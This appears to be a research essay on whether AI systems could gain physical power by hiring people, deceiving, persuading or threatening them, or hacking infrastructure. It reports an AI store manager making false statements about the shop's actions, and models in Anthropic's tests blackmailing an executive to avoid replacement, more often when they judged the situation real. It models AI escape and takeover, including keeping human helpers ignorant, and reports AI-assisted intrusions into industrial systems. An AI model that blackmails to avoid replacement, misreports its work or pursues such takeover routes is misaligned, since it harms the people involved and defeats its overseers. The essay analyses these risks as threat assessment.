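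However, Luna did hire staff. Andon Labs also runs a café with AI, and Fortune (2026) reported that the café's lead agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, held phone interviews and made offers without human help. Software can therefore recruit people by itself, though not yet especially well.

Luna then made mistakes in the staff schedule and placed large orders the shop didn't need, all within the first two weeks, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, also reports that Luna made false statements about what the shop had done and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

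In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and had responded to the lateness only with warnings and extra training. It recommended dismissal after staff at Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker still suited the job. The staff reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the worker themselves. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

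Some of the staff seem to have enjoyed the job. One told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest he'd ever had, because his manager was "a damn near non-entity". Felix, a clerk whom Slashdot quotes from *IEEE Spectrum*, considers Luna a decent manager and likes its flexibility about time off. But he also says it's almost as if he runs the shop and the AI has a checklist. He sometimes ignores an instruction to check something in the back, to avoid leaving the shop floor empty. Luna also repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover in photos for a loose coaster and told him to pick it up.

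By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI. Here is how the parts of a hire divided between Luna and the people around it:

| Part of the hire | What Luna did | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a worker | Advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by phone | Andon Labs became the legal employer |
| Describing the task | Briefed painters and sent staff instructions | Clerks judged which instructions made sense |
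| Paying | Paid painters after the job | Andon Labs supplied the money and the card |
| Checking the result | Used cameras and photos | Clerks could see when it had misread one |
| Handling failure | Gave warnings and arranged training | The lab reminded it of its rules, then reviewed and carried out the dismissal |

Better models will probably fix many of the problems in the middle column. Stronger models have come out since the one Luna runs on, and losing track of a policy or mistaking a cover for a coaster are ordinary errors of memory and vision. But even a more capable agent would need someone with legal standing to sign the lease and the employment contracts. Andon Labs supplied these and the money for that reason, and because it wanted the workers to have guaranteed pay and full legal protection.

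In September, Andon Labs announced Pion, an agent with access to email, phone and banking that is meant to run any organisation. It is only a research preview with a waiting list, but it should show whether an agent does better in businesses that its developers didn't set up.

### Who is responsible for the work?

An agent that hires people gains their physical abilities, such as driving, lifting things and meeting other people, as well as senses that software lacks. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a legal paper based mainly on UK law, starts from this point. Krook writes that earlier research assumed AI would need advanced robots for physical tasks, if it could do them at all. He argues that fairly simple agents could already commit physical crimes through the people they hire, and asks whom a court could convict.

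Most serious crimes require both an act and a guilty state of mind. Someone who performs the act without knowing it is part of a crime is an "innocent agent", and the person who arranged it is responsible. Krook cites an old case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and gave the rest to their child, who died. Because she did not know about the poison, the court convicted Saunders of murder even though she had handed over the apple.

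This reasoning is harder to apply if a program arranged the deed. The program is not a legal person and can't have a guilty mind in the law's sense, so the court has to consider the user and the developer. In one of Krook's scenarios, a user tells an agent to make lots of money and later discovers that it has hired people to set up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user didn't intend a crime and the developer didn't foresee one, so if the workers didn't know they were taking part in one, there may be nobody to convict.

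Krook assesses the liability of the user, the agent, the developer and the hired worker in five such scenarios, giving 20 outcomes. By his count, only one party is clearly liable in only one scenario, where the user sets out to commit a crime. Ten other outcomes depend on what the party knew or intended, or on negligence. In the remaining nine, the party escapes liability.

The count makes the gap look wider than it is. Five of the nine are the agent itself, which no court could convict under present law. A prosecutor also doesn't need every party to be guilty. In all five scenarios, a worker who knew about the crime could be liable, and Krook thinks that deliberately not asking questions might be enough. The gap exists only when nobody involved knew what was going on, or when the person who knew can't be found.

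It should also shrink as agents become more familiar. Negligence depends on what a reasonable person could foresee, and once everyone knows that agents sometimes break the law, a user who gives one a credit card and leaves it unsupervised will find it harder to claim that they couldn't have foreseen a crime. Krook doesn't want to wait for this, so he proposes strict liability for users and workers where a risk is common knowledge, which would make them liable even without bad intent. He proposes the same for developers whose agents endanger society as a whole. He rejects punishing the agent, because its user could start another one.

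Liability affects how easily software could gain physical power, because people who might go to prison for what their agents hire others to do have a strong reason to watch those agents. Without that reason, an agent could go on hiring for some time before anyone checked. Liability doesn't physically stop anyone, though, and Krook's argument is about crime rather than takeover.

### Payment, ownership, proof and refusal

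Banks and card companies generally check their customers' identities, and software has no identity documents. Krook assumes that the user gives the software card details or a login, which is what Andon Labs did. Workers' profiles on RentAHuman also include cryptocurrency wallet addresses, so software could pay them from a wallet it controls without a bank. However, clients priced 290 of the 303 listings from February in dollars or euros. An agent with a wallet would also need a source of money, and most landlords and suppliers expect a bank transfer and an invoice with a name on it. Identity checks are therefore a serious obstacle for an agent that has escaped from its owner, but they hardly hinder one whose owner carelessly or willingly gives it access to an account.

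A program can't own a building or sign a lease either. The usual answer is a company, because the law already treats companies as persons and the people behind one can leave its decisions to software. JURIST cites a forty-year-old warning by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen that a company could lose all its humans without anyone noticing, since its products and paperwork would look the same. Andon Market has gone some way towards this. Luna told Sherwood News that whether it should own a share of the shop was "probably above my pay grade", and that the shop belonged entirely to Andon Labs.

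But a program that works through a company or a human front still depends on people it can't legally compel. Whoever signs the lease is the legal tenant. If they keep the money, sell the equipment or call the police, the program can't sue them, and the courts will enforce their rights rather than the program's. Andon Labs could close its shop tomorrow whatever Luna advised. Karnofsky's "AI headquarters" needs allies who would hold the property for the AI systems even when this became dangerous and betraying them became profitable, and ordinary wages buy much less loyalty than that.

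Krook discusses a proposal for "A-corps", which would group a user's agents into a kind of corporation that could sign contracts and spend money on the user's behalf. To make agents accountable, each agent's actions would be traceable to a named person, and a court could fine the A-corp or bankrupt it, which would make the agents easier to shut down. But A-corps would also make it easier for agents to hire, rent and buy, because they would no longer need to use a person's name for each contract.

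Checking work from a distance is a more practical difficulty. Clients on RentAHuman demand evidence. YeckehZaare found that 37% of tasks called for a photo, 27% for a video and 31% for something that identified the worker. This is good enough for many errands, such as photographing a shopfront, but much less useful for jobs whose faults are hidden, such as wiring behind a wall. Somebody also still has to interpret the images correctly.

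An agent could hire a second person to do or check the same job. If a project takes 20 separate hires, each with a 90% chance of going right, the chance that they all go right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With two independent workers on each task, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 99% per task and about 82% for the whole project. The wage bill doubles, which an agent with money might accept. But these figures hold only if the agent can tell which worker did the job properly and the two fail for unrelated reasons. If the instruction itself is wrong, as it was with the electrical cover, both workers will be following the same wrong instruction. Luna's mistake did no harm because Felix knew what he was looking at, so a capable worker on site can partly substitute for good supervision.

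The same worker can also refuse. Felix already ignores instructions he thinks are foolish, without consequences. A worker who suspected a crime would have better reasons to refuse, especially since he may be the only person the police can find. Krook points out that the police would then have a strong incentive to hold him responsible. As stories of this kind spread, workers may start asking who is paying and why, and Krook thinks courts might eventually require them to take reasonable care.

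When a worker refuses a job, an agent can ask someone else. With hundreds of thousands of profiles to choose from, it could keep asking after many refusals, and the errand in Porto suggests that a harmless request needs no explanation. Reports are a more serious problem, because one worker who goes to the police can expose an operation that a hundred others were happy to join. If each of *n* workers independently had even a 2% chance of reporting what they saw, the chance that none of them did would be 0.98ⁿ, or about 13% for a hundred workers. This risk hardly affects a shop or a warehouse, because ordinary legal work gives workers nothing to report. For work that people would object to, the agent would have to keep them from understanding it or find some leverage over them other than pay.

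## Can software trick, persuade or threaten people into acting for it?

Someone who would refuse a job if they understood it may still do it because they don't know whom or what it serves (deception), have come to agree with it (persuasion), or fear what happens if they refuse (coercion).

To deceive someone, the software needs a believable story and has to hide the truth until the job is done. Persuasion takes longer because the software has to win the person's trust, but it gains a helper who can know the plan. To coerce someone, it needs a credible threat and has to make going to the police seem worse than obeying.

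Human handlers have tricked, persuaded and threatened people they never met into acting for them, using the internet. Courts have examined some of these cases closely, which makes those cases better evidence than most of what exists about AI.

### Saboteurs hired by text message

On 20 March 2024, two young men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that companies used to send aid and satellite equipment to Ukraine. The Wagner Group, a mercenary organisation tied to the Russian state, had ordered the attack. In *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025), the Central Criminal Court judge put the damage at about £1.3 million and pointed out that no Russian national had to cross a border or risk capture.

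The order passed through several people. Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer who sympathised with Russia, contacted a Wagner account called "Privet Bot" on the messaging app Telegram. The Record reports that a human operated the account, despite its name. Earl offered the job to an online contact, Jake Reeves. Reeves passed it to a friend, who found two more men and a driver. Only Earl knew the purpose of the fire at the time. The driver said he had not known what the others were going to do, and a jury cleared him.

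The attack was cheap and badly carried out. The BBC's *Why small-time criminals burned a London warehouse for Russia's mercenary group Wagner* quotes a list of jobs in which Earl priced the warehouse arson at £1,000. Privet Bot complained that Earl had rushed ahead without approval and said it would now be impossible to pay. The men below him were furious. One of them had dropped a knife with his DNA on it at the scene. Police arrested Earl three weeks after the fire, and he received a 17-year sentence.

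In May 2025, Roman Lavrynovych, aged 21, set fire to a car and the front doors of two houses in north London for a stranger he knew as "EL". Keir Starmer, the British prime minister at the time of the fires, owned one of the houses and had once owned the car. According to the Central Criminal Court's *Sentencing Remarks R v Lavrynovych Ors* (2026), Lavrynovych neither knew nor cared whose car it was. He was short of food and wanted money for his father's medical treatment.

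EL demanded a video of the burning car as proof. Lavrynovych handed his phone to a helper who did not know what the job was. The helper filmed for two seconds, realised what was happening and ran away. When EL sent Lavrynovych back the next day to film more, the car was gone, so he got nothing. He still accepted the next two jobs, and people were asleep in the houses when he lit the fires.

The judge called the cause behind these three fires unknown and did not link EL to any state. But the Leyton fire belongs to a larger Russian campaign. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute, counts 151 incidents in Europe linked to Russia between February 2022 and February 2026. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) reports that about 95% of the 172 known perpetrators had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Nearly all wanted money. Recruiters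 often began with a simple task, then offered more pay for more serious work. About half of the perpetrators travelled to the target country for the job, and most of those who did were paid a few hundred euros.

Moscow denies involvement. *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) links the use of outsiders to Europe's expulsion of hundreds of Russian officers since 2022. If that is right, Russia recruited strangers partly because it had lost better-trained people.

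Most of the attacks were carried out. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that an earlier version of the count had 89 completed incidents and 21 foiled ones, but a completed incident can be a botched fire or some graffiti. The count also leaves out cases where nobody identifies the culprit. Germany recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, and the authorities there rarely find out who was responsible. Court records therefore over-represent clumsy recruits and may omit some successful attacks.

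In both London cases, the handler chose a target, gave instructions, watched a video and promised money, all by phone. A language model could do most of that if it had the money, but it would have the same trouble getting good work from recruits. Luna, the AI shop manager, got by despite giving poor instructions because a clerk understood the shop and could correct them. Keeping a recruit ignorant to protect the secret makes him worse at the job, because a man who doesn't know why a warehouse matters can't tell whether he has done enough damage to it.

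### Laptops in spare bedrooms

North Korea's remote workers are perhaps the closest human parallel to Karnofsky's population of AI workers. Thousands of trained programmers, many of them in China or Russia, take remote jobs at Western companies under false identities. Sanctions forbid this, and an employer who finds out will fire the worker. The programmers can do the work online, but an American employer wants to send a laptop to an American address, so they need someone living there to receive it.

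Christina Chapman, from Arizona, was one such person. Someone contacted her through LinkedIn in 2020 and asked her to "be the U.S. face" of their company, according to WYSU (2025). For three years she received laptops, kept them running at home so that workers abroad could log in, and passed on their pay. She labelled each machine with a company and a stolen identity, and at one point hired two assistants. She pleaded guilty but told the FBI she hadn't known North Korea was involved (Gerut, 2025, *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million*).

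The two US Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* defendants, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, worked on a similar scale. Two smaller cases appear in the US Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. Here is what the schemes brought in and what the Americans received:

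| People in the US | Period | Money the scheme brought in | Their pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | About three years | $17.1 million | $176,850 |
| Kejia Wang, Zhenxing Wang and four others | 2021 to October 2024 | More than $5 million | Nearly $700,000 |
| Erick Prince | June 2020 to August 2024 | More than $943,000 | $89,000 |
| Matthew Knoot | July 2022 to August 2023 | More than $250,000 | $15,100 |

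The Americans received between about 1% and 14% of the money, a low price for a physical presence in a hostile country. The US Treasury estimated that all such schemes brought in nearly $800 million in 2024, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

The deception was often only partial. Prince knew that the workers lived abroad and used false identities. A host who knows that much has good reason to keep quiet, because going to the police means confessing. Kejia Wang, who supervised at least five other hosts, knew much more. He travelled to China twice to discuss the scheme, and met people including a former classmate he knew to be North Korean.

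Software's lack of personal ties may be a disadvantage in recruiting people. A stranger can look after a laptop, but Wang also helped to set up shell companies whose bank accounts received millions of dollars, and personal ties may have made it easier to trust him with the accounts. Similarly, ICCT reports that acquaintances from before the war often recruited Ukrainian refugees for Russia. An AI system would have to build such a relationship from nothing or pretend to be somebody the person already knew.

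Employers have added checks, and the North Koreans have hired people to pass them. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*, cites an FBI warning that they now pay Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews, give fingerprints and take urine tests. They also pay freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to do some of the work. The North Koreans already use AI for part of the deception. Gerut describes workers who use it to manage a dozen or more false identities, and a joint government alert published by IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, warns that they use it to hide who they are.

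Some of these arrangements last. Prosecutors allege that two men hosted laptops from 2019 to 2026, while Earl's arrangement lasted only three weeks after his fire. Computers in a spare bedroom attract less attention than a burned warehouse. But a host can't keep control of the site once the police arrive. In September 2026, American officers searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 devices. The North Koreans had earned money and gained access to company systems, but they had no lasting control of the rooms they depended on.

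They also had the support of a state, which trained and housed them. An escaped AI system would start without that support, but it wouldn't need food, and it could run many more workers if it found enough computers.

### Borrowing a boss's authority

A deceiver can get much more from someone who already has authority than from a stranger recruited to set a fire. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The people he saw were deepfakes, synthetic copies of real people's faces and voices. The employee had been suspicious, but he put his doubts aside and later sent the fraudsters $25.6 million in 15 transfers (Fortune, 2024).

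That is more than Chapman's workers earned from 309 companies in three years. The fraudsters didn't have to recruit or pay the employee, because he thought he was doing his normal job. Arup's chief information officer told the World Economic Forum (2025) that people with "very little technical skill" can now copy a voice, an image or a video.

The same trick could make a depot manager release equipment or a technician open a door. It works best for acts that are finished before anyone checks. One conversation with the real finance chief would have ended the Arup fraud. Factory staff who took orders from an impersonated boss for months would have many chances to check with the real one, unless the software also controlled every channel they might use to do so.

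### Changing minds

Persuasion could solve this problem, because software doesn't need to hide its plan from someone it has convinced to help. Language models are good at changing what people say they think. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), almost 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 models about political issues. On average, a conversation moved people's agreement by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. The most persuasive setup moved it by about 16 points. Training and prompting a model to persuade mattered more than the model's size or whether it tailored its arguments to the individual. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

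*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 Americans debated either a person or the model. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, the odds that the opponent would come to agree with it more were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage. The two experiments differ on how much it matters to tailor arguments to the person, but in both, a short chat with a machine changed people's answers.

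The participants only had to move a slider on a screen, though. They risked no money, friends or freedom, and nobody was trying to talk them out of it. A person can agree that a war is unjust and still refuse to burn a warehouse over it. People also had no settled view on many of the issues. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), conversations about the 2024 US presidential candidates moved preferences by less than 4 points out of 100, though similar tests in Canada and Poland moved them by about 10.

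The Russian cases suggest that belief rarely leads people to carry out attacks. ICCT found a clear pro-Kremlin stance in only 26 of the 172 perpetrators, and most of those 26 still accepted money. All but one of the 26 knew they were working for Russian intelligence, and they were often paid several thousand euros, arguably because they would take on more sophisticated attacks. Several had approached the Russian services themselves, so it seems to have been easier to find sympathizers than to convert people.

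Software would be good at finding people willing to commit a serious crime for a cause, and in a large population a small shift in willingness could create many more of them. Suppose that this willingness followed a bell curve and that only people at least four standard deviations above the current average would act, or about 32 in a million. If software moved everyone up by 0.3 of a standard deviation, the number would more than triple, to about 108, even though most people's behaviour would not change. But this assumes that willingness to act moves as easily as opinion, which the slider experiments did not test.

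People have also formed much stronger bonds with chatbots than an experiment lasting a few minutes could produce. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, some users described the loss as a bereavement, and so many protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. The protests helped keep a program running without the program having to organise them. But protesting was legal and easy, and OpenAI still retired the model from ChatGPT the following February.

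On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot on the app Replika, which he regarded as his girlfriend. When he told it that he was an assassin, it said it was impressed. The case shows that a fairly primitive chatbot can encourage someone throughout a grave crime, but not that a chatbot can turn an ordinary person into an attacker, because Chail was seriously ill and the idea was his own. A system looking for such people might find some, but they would be unreliable as guards or factory managers.

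### Threats

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the best-known evidence on AI and coercion, tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In one scenario, a model with access to company email learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

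The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement and had made sure they would find out about the affair. The researchers knew of no such behaviour in real use. The models' behaviour also seems to have depended on whether they treated the situation as real. Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. Anthropic has since reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer blackmail anyone in this test.

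That improvement is in the models' behavior, but they can still spot a damaging secret and write a threatening email, and someone could still tell a model with weaker safeguards to do so. The tests also stop once the model has sent its threat. No real executive had to decide whether to give in, call a lawyer or switch the system off, so the 96% is a rate of attempts and doesn't measure how often coercion would work.

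Human cases give a little evidence on threats. According to Vibe 107.6, Lavrynovych told the jury that he had at first refused £3,000 to burn the car, and that EL then said he knew where Lavrynovych lived and that refusing "might be dangerous". The judge, however, called Lavrynovych "easily bought" and found that he had taken the work for cash. Threats may have played some part, but money is enough to explain what he did.

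The North Korean schemes include clearer threats. The FBI says that workers caught by their employers sometimes threaten violence or the release of company data unless they get paid. These workers have also hired people in the United States to visit companies and the homes of laptop hosts. Someone on another continent can therefore frighten a person at home, but only by finding someone else willing to go there, and software would need to do the same.

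Blackmail depends on a secret, and publishing the secret ends the blackmailer's hold over the victim. Victims also know that something is wrong, which a deceived helper may never realise, and they have a reason to turn against the blackmailer as soon as they think they can get away with it. Blackmail is therefore better suited to getting one password or signature than years of careful work.

### Can a divided plot stay secret?

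titotal's objection that some of an AI's human servants would tip somebody off applies to every plot that needs many people. Those who take the threat seriously answer that no servant has to see the whole. In Yudkowsky's story, the person who mixes the vials doesn't know what is in them.

The Leyton case supports part of each argument. The plotters talked a lot. Earl told online contacts that he worked for a private military company, and three days before the fire he sent part of the warehouse's postcode to Ashton Evans, a drug dealer. Reeves boasted to a friend. But when Evans later heard about a second plot, against a Russian dissident's businesses in Mayfair, he offered to help instead of reporting it, and went to prison for it.

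The police reached Earl another way. Counter-terrorism detectives took over the case after learning that somebody had set fire to another of the same company's warehouses, in Madrid, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Group convicted after Russian-ordered arson attack in London*. The Crown Prosecution Service's *How the CPS used new National Security Act legislation* lists security camera footage, phone data and a car registered to the driver among the evidence against the group. Keeping the men ignorant of Wagner did not hide any of this evidence.

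An operation can fail because somebody talks or because somebody leaves a trace, and dividing the work reduces only the first risk. If each of a hundred workers had a 2% chance of reporting, the chance that all of them kept quiet would be only about 13%. If only five understood enough to have anything to report, that chance would rise to 0.98⁵, or about 90%. But if the plan also included ten visible crimes, each with a 20% chance of leading the police to someone, the chance that the police found nobody would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, however little the culprits knew. Extra people may even increase the risk of leaving a trace, since each brings another phone and another car.

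The division did protect the person at the top. Detectives found Privet Bot's messages on Earl's phone, but the operator remained out of reach. Gabrielius Landsbergis, Lithuania's former foreign minister, compared fighting the campaign to "whack-a-mole" in a CNN report carried by KRDO, because Russia easily replaces each recruit with several others. UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia* describes how one recruiter, a dance teacher in Russia, enlisted at least a dozen people for sabotage in four EU countries in 2024. An AI system that could run thousands of conversations with recruits at once could keep operating while losing recruits faster than any human handler could replace them.

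Approaching more people also creates more witnesses. If software approached a million people, and one in a thousand agreed while another one in a thousand went to the police, it would gain 1,000 recruits but also prompt 1,000 police reports. Wagner partly avoided this problem by advertising. A Telegram channel with more than 500,000 subscribers carried at least eight notices inviting people to contact Privet Bot, so willing people came forward themselves. The police could read the notices too, but they still had to work out who had answered.

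Dividing the work also succeeds only when a job can be split into small pieces. The Jerusalem Post's *German court convicts Ukrainian man over Russian parcel bomb plot* reports that a German court found Russian organisers had arranged shipments simply to explore openings for future sabotage. Someone can post a parcel, host a laptop or start a fire without knowing why. The people who hold Karnofsky's "AI headquarters" can't stay ignorant, because sooner or later officers will come to the gate and explain what is inside. The software then needs people who will stay even though they know what they are defending.

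## Can software control infrastructure by breaking into it?

Hacking seems to let software operate equipment without human helpers, who might refuse or tell someone. A pump starts when its controller sends the right signal, no matter who wrote the instruction. Human hackers have wrecked centrifuges and cut power to homes by hacking control systems, and in 2026 AI models moved industrial equipment in a laboratory test. But nearly all of the evidence concerns disruption, which workers at a power station or waterworks are well placed to undo.

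### From the office network to the pump

In the waterworks described earlier, the PLC checks the tank's water level against a set value, usually several times a second, and starts a pump when the level is too low. Operators in the control room watch the level on a screen and can change the set value. Where a fault could hurt people, engineers usually add a separate safety system, with its own sensors and controllers, that shuts equipment down when something like pressure passes a limit. Many machines also have a switch that lets a worker turn off automatic control and run them by hand.

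To do serious damage, an intruder who can change the PLC's instructions may also have to hide the problem from the operators, defeat the safety system and finish before someone intervenes at the panel. In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant reached the safety controllers but made a mistake, and the controllers shut the plant down.

Stored water gives the staff time to respond. If the tank holds 2,000 cubic metres and the town uses 200 an hour, the taps keep running for ten hours after the pump stops. An electricity grid stores very little, so homes lose power as soon as a circuit breaker opens. But if nothing is damaged, closing the breaker restores it just as quickly.

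Companies usually keep the computers that handle email and bills on a different network from the ones that run machinery, with only a few guarded connections between them. Security engineers call this segmentation. An intruder in the office network still has to get from there into the machinery network, work out which controller does what, and know enough about the process to choose a command that would have a significant effect.

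An attack on office computers can still stop a plant if it worries the owner enough to shut the plant down. In May 2021, criminals locked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline for about five days as a precaution and paid the criminals roughly $4.4 million. The attack interrupted the fuel supply, but it did not show that the criminals could operate the pipeline.

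### Centrifuges and blackouts

Stuxnet, a malicious program that researchers found in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium plant in Natanz. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted responsibility. The plant had no internet connection, so the program had to get in through people and their equipment. It then changed the centrifuges' speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Ralph Langner, a German control-systems expert who analysed the code, argued that the attackers could have destroyed far more machines at once but chose to wear them out slowly so that the Iranians would blame themselves.

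The two attacks on Ukraine's power grid, which Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, were much less subtle. In December 2015, intruders took over operators' screens at three regional electricity companies and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations. A year later, intruders used custom-built software to cut power at a large substation near Kyiv.

| Attack | Preparation | Physical result | Recovery |
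|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | Several years, reportedly with tests on real centrifuges | About 1,000 centrifuges lost | Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | At least six months inside the companies' networks | About 225,000 customers without power | One to six hours, then months of reduced automation |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Months, including the custom software | Part of Kyiv without power | About an hour |

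The 2015 attackers spent more than 700 hours inside the networks for every hour the power was out. Robert Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway, who analysed the attack for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, thought the attackers' greatest strength was this long study of their targets, more than their tools. The companies' staff restored power by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. Older equipment helped them, because a breaker with a handle can work without a computer.

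The 2016 attackers may have wanted to cause much more than an hour-long blackout. Joe Slowik, then at the security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that they had also tried to disable protective equipment so that restoring power would damage the grid. That part of the attack failed. Lasting damage seems much harder to cause than a blackout, even for a state with time to prepare.

### What AI models can do in tests

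The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attack or defence. In April 2026, it published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, about a new Anthropic model. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

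The model failed "Cooling Tower", a cyber range about industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections. The failure therefore showed little about its ability to attack the equipment itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed for the same reason, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, weeks later, a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Ten attempts is a small sample, and three successes would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The networks were also small and undefended, and AISI had given the model its initial access. The model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm, whereas a real intruder who fails seven times out of ten gives the defenders seven chances to notice.

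AISI then built harder ranges. One of them, Zero Energy, simulates a research company's office network, despite its name. It has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

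This test also had caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The range had automatic protection on its computers, but no staff or AI system responded to incidents. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, the best models got through much tougher unmonitored office IT eight months after ordinary office IT had stopped Mythos Preview in April.

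The most direct test on industrial equipment comes from Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that sells cybersecurity services. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in the firm's isolated laboratory. Starting from a breach at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. They found their way around unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment. This weakens the idea that unfamiliar machinery would stump a model. However, the laboratory equipment wasn't serving a real community, and moving a machine on command is much easier than running a plant for a week.

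In the summer of 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude Sonnet 4 to re-create cyberattacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. They estimated that the work took three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. But the researchers had prepared tools for the model and already knew which attacks they wanted to reproduce.

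Frenos, a company that sells security testing for industrial systems, studied only how well AI models plan attacks. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes nearly 17,000 tests of ten models, including 2,520 attempts to produce a complete attack plan from information about a target. Three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others, which Frenos counted among the frontier models, succeeded 17.9% to 31.9% of the time.

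Frenos did not name the models, but the three that scored about 90% must be closed, because the best foreign open-weight model (one that anybody can download) scored 36.2% and the best American one scored 5.2%. It is unclear why those three did so much better than the three "frontier" models. Safeguards may have made some models refuse, or Frenos may define "frontier" differently from other people. The result also fits poorly with Sabin's summary that the most advanced models are the most dangerous planners. The test covered only plans on paper, so it doesn't show whether they would work on real equipment, where a valve might stick.

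### Intrusions in 2026

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations with the help of Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. One was Monterrey's water and drainage utility. Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, examined over 350 files from that intrusion and published its findings in *AI in the Breach*.

The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to survey it. Without being told to look for industrial systems, Claude found a server that connected the offices with industrial equipment, recognised what it was for, and rated it a valuable target. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) adds that the attacker had been looking for data to steal until then. Claude read the manufacturer's documents and tried many times to guess the server's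 password. Every attempt failed, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker had reached the control equipment.

In the Monterrey case, an AI model supplied knowledge that its user apparently lacked. Dragos thinks such help makes industrial systems more visible to intruders already in the office network, but it found no new industrial attack methods in the case. It also thought that public discussion sometimes exaggerated what autonomous AI could do to infrastructure. Dragos made that judgement before the Booz Allen and Zero Energy tests, so it is a better guide to what criminals were doing in early 2026 than to what the best models can do now.

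In August, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warned that unidentified attackers were using AI-written scripts to target poorly protected Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs) in sectors such as energy, water and food. The attackers disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The US agencies said AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write such tools. They judged that the attackers were probably still doing reconnaissance to prepare for later disruption.

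By then, other attacks had had physical effects. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, reports that dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had suffered intrusions that allegedly involved Iranian hackers. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, reports that the hackers affected the water pressure in some towns and that officials told people to boil their water as a precaution. She also cites a report in The Telegraph that Iran-backed hackers had caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant without affecting the country's wider supply.

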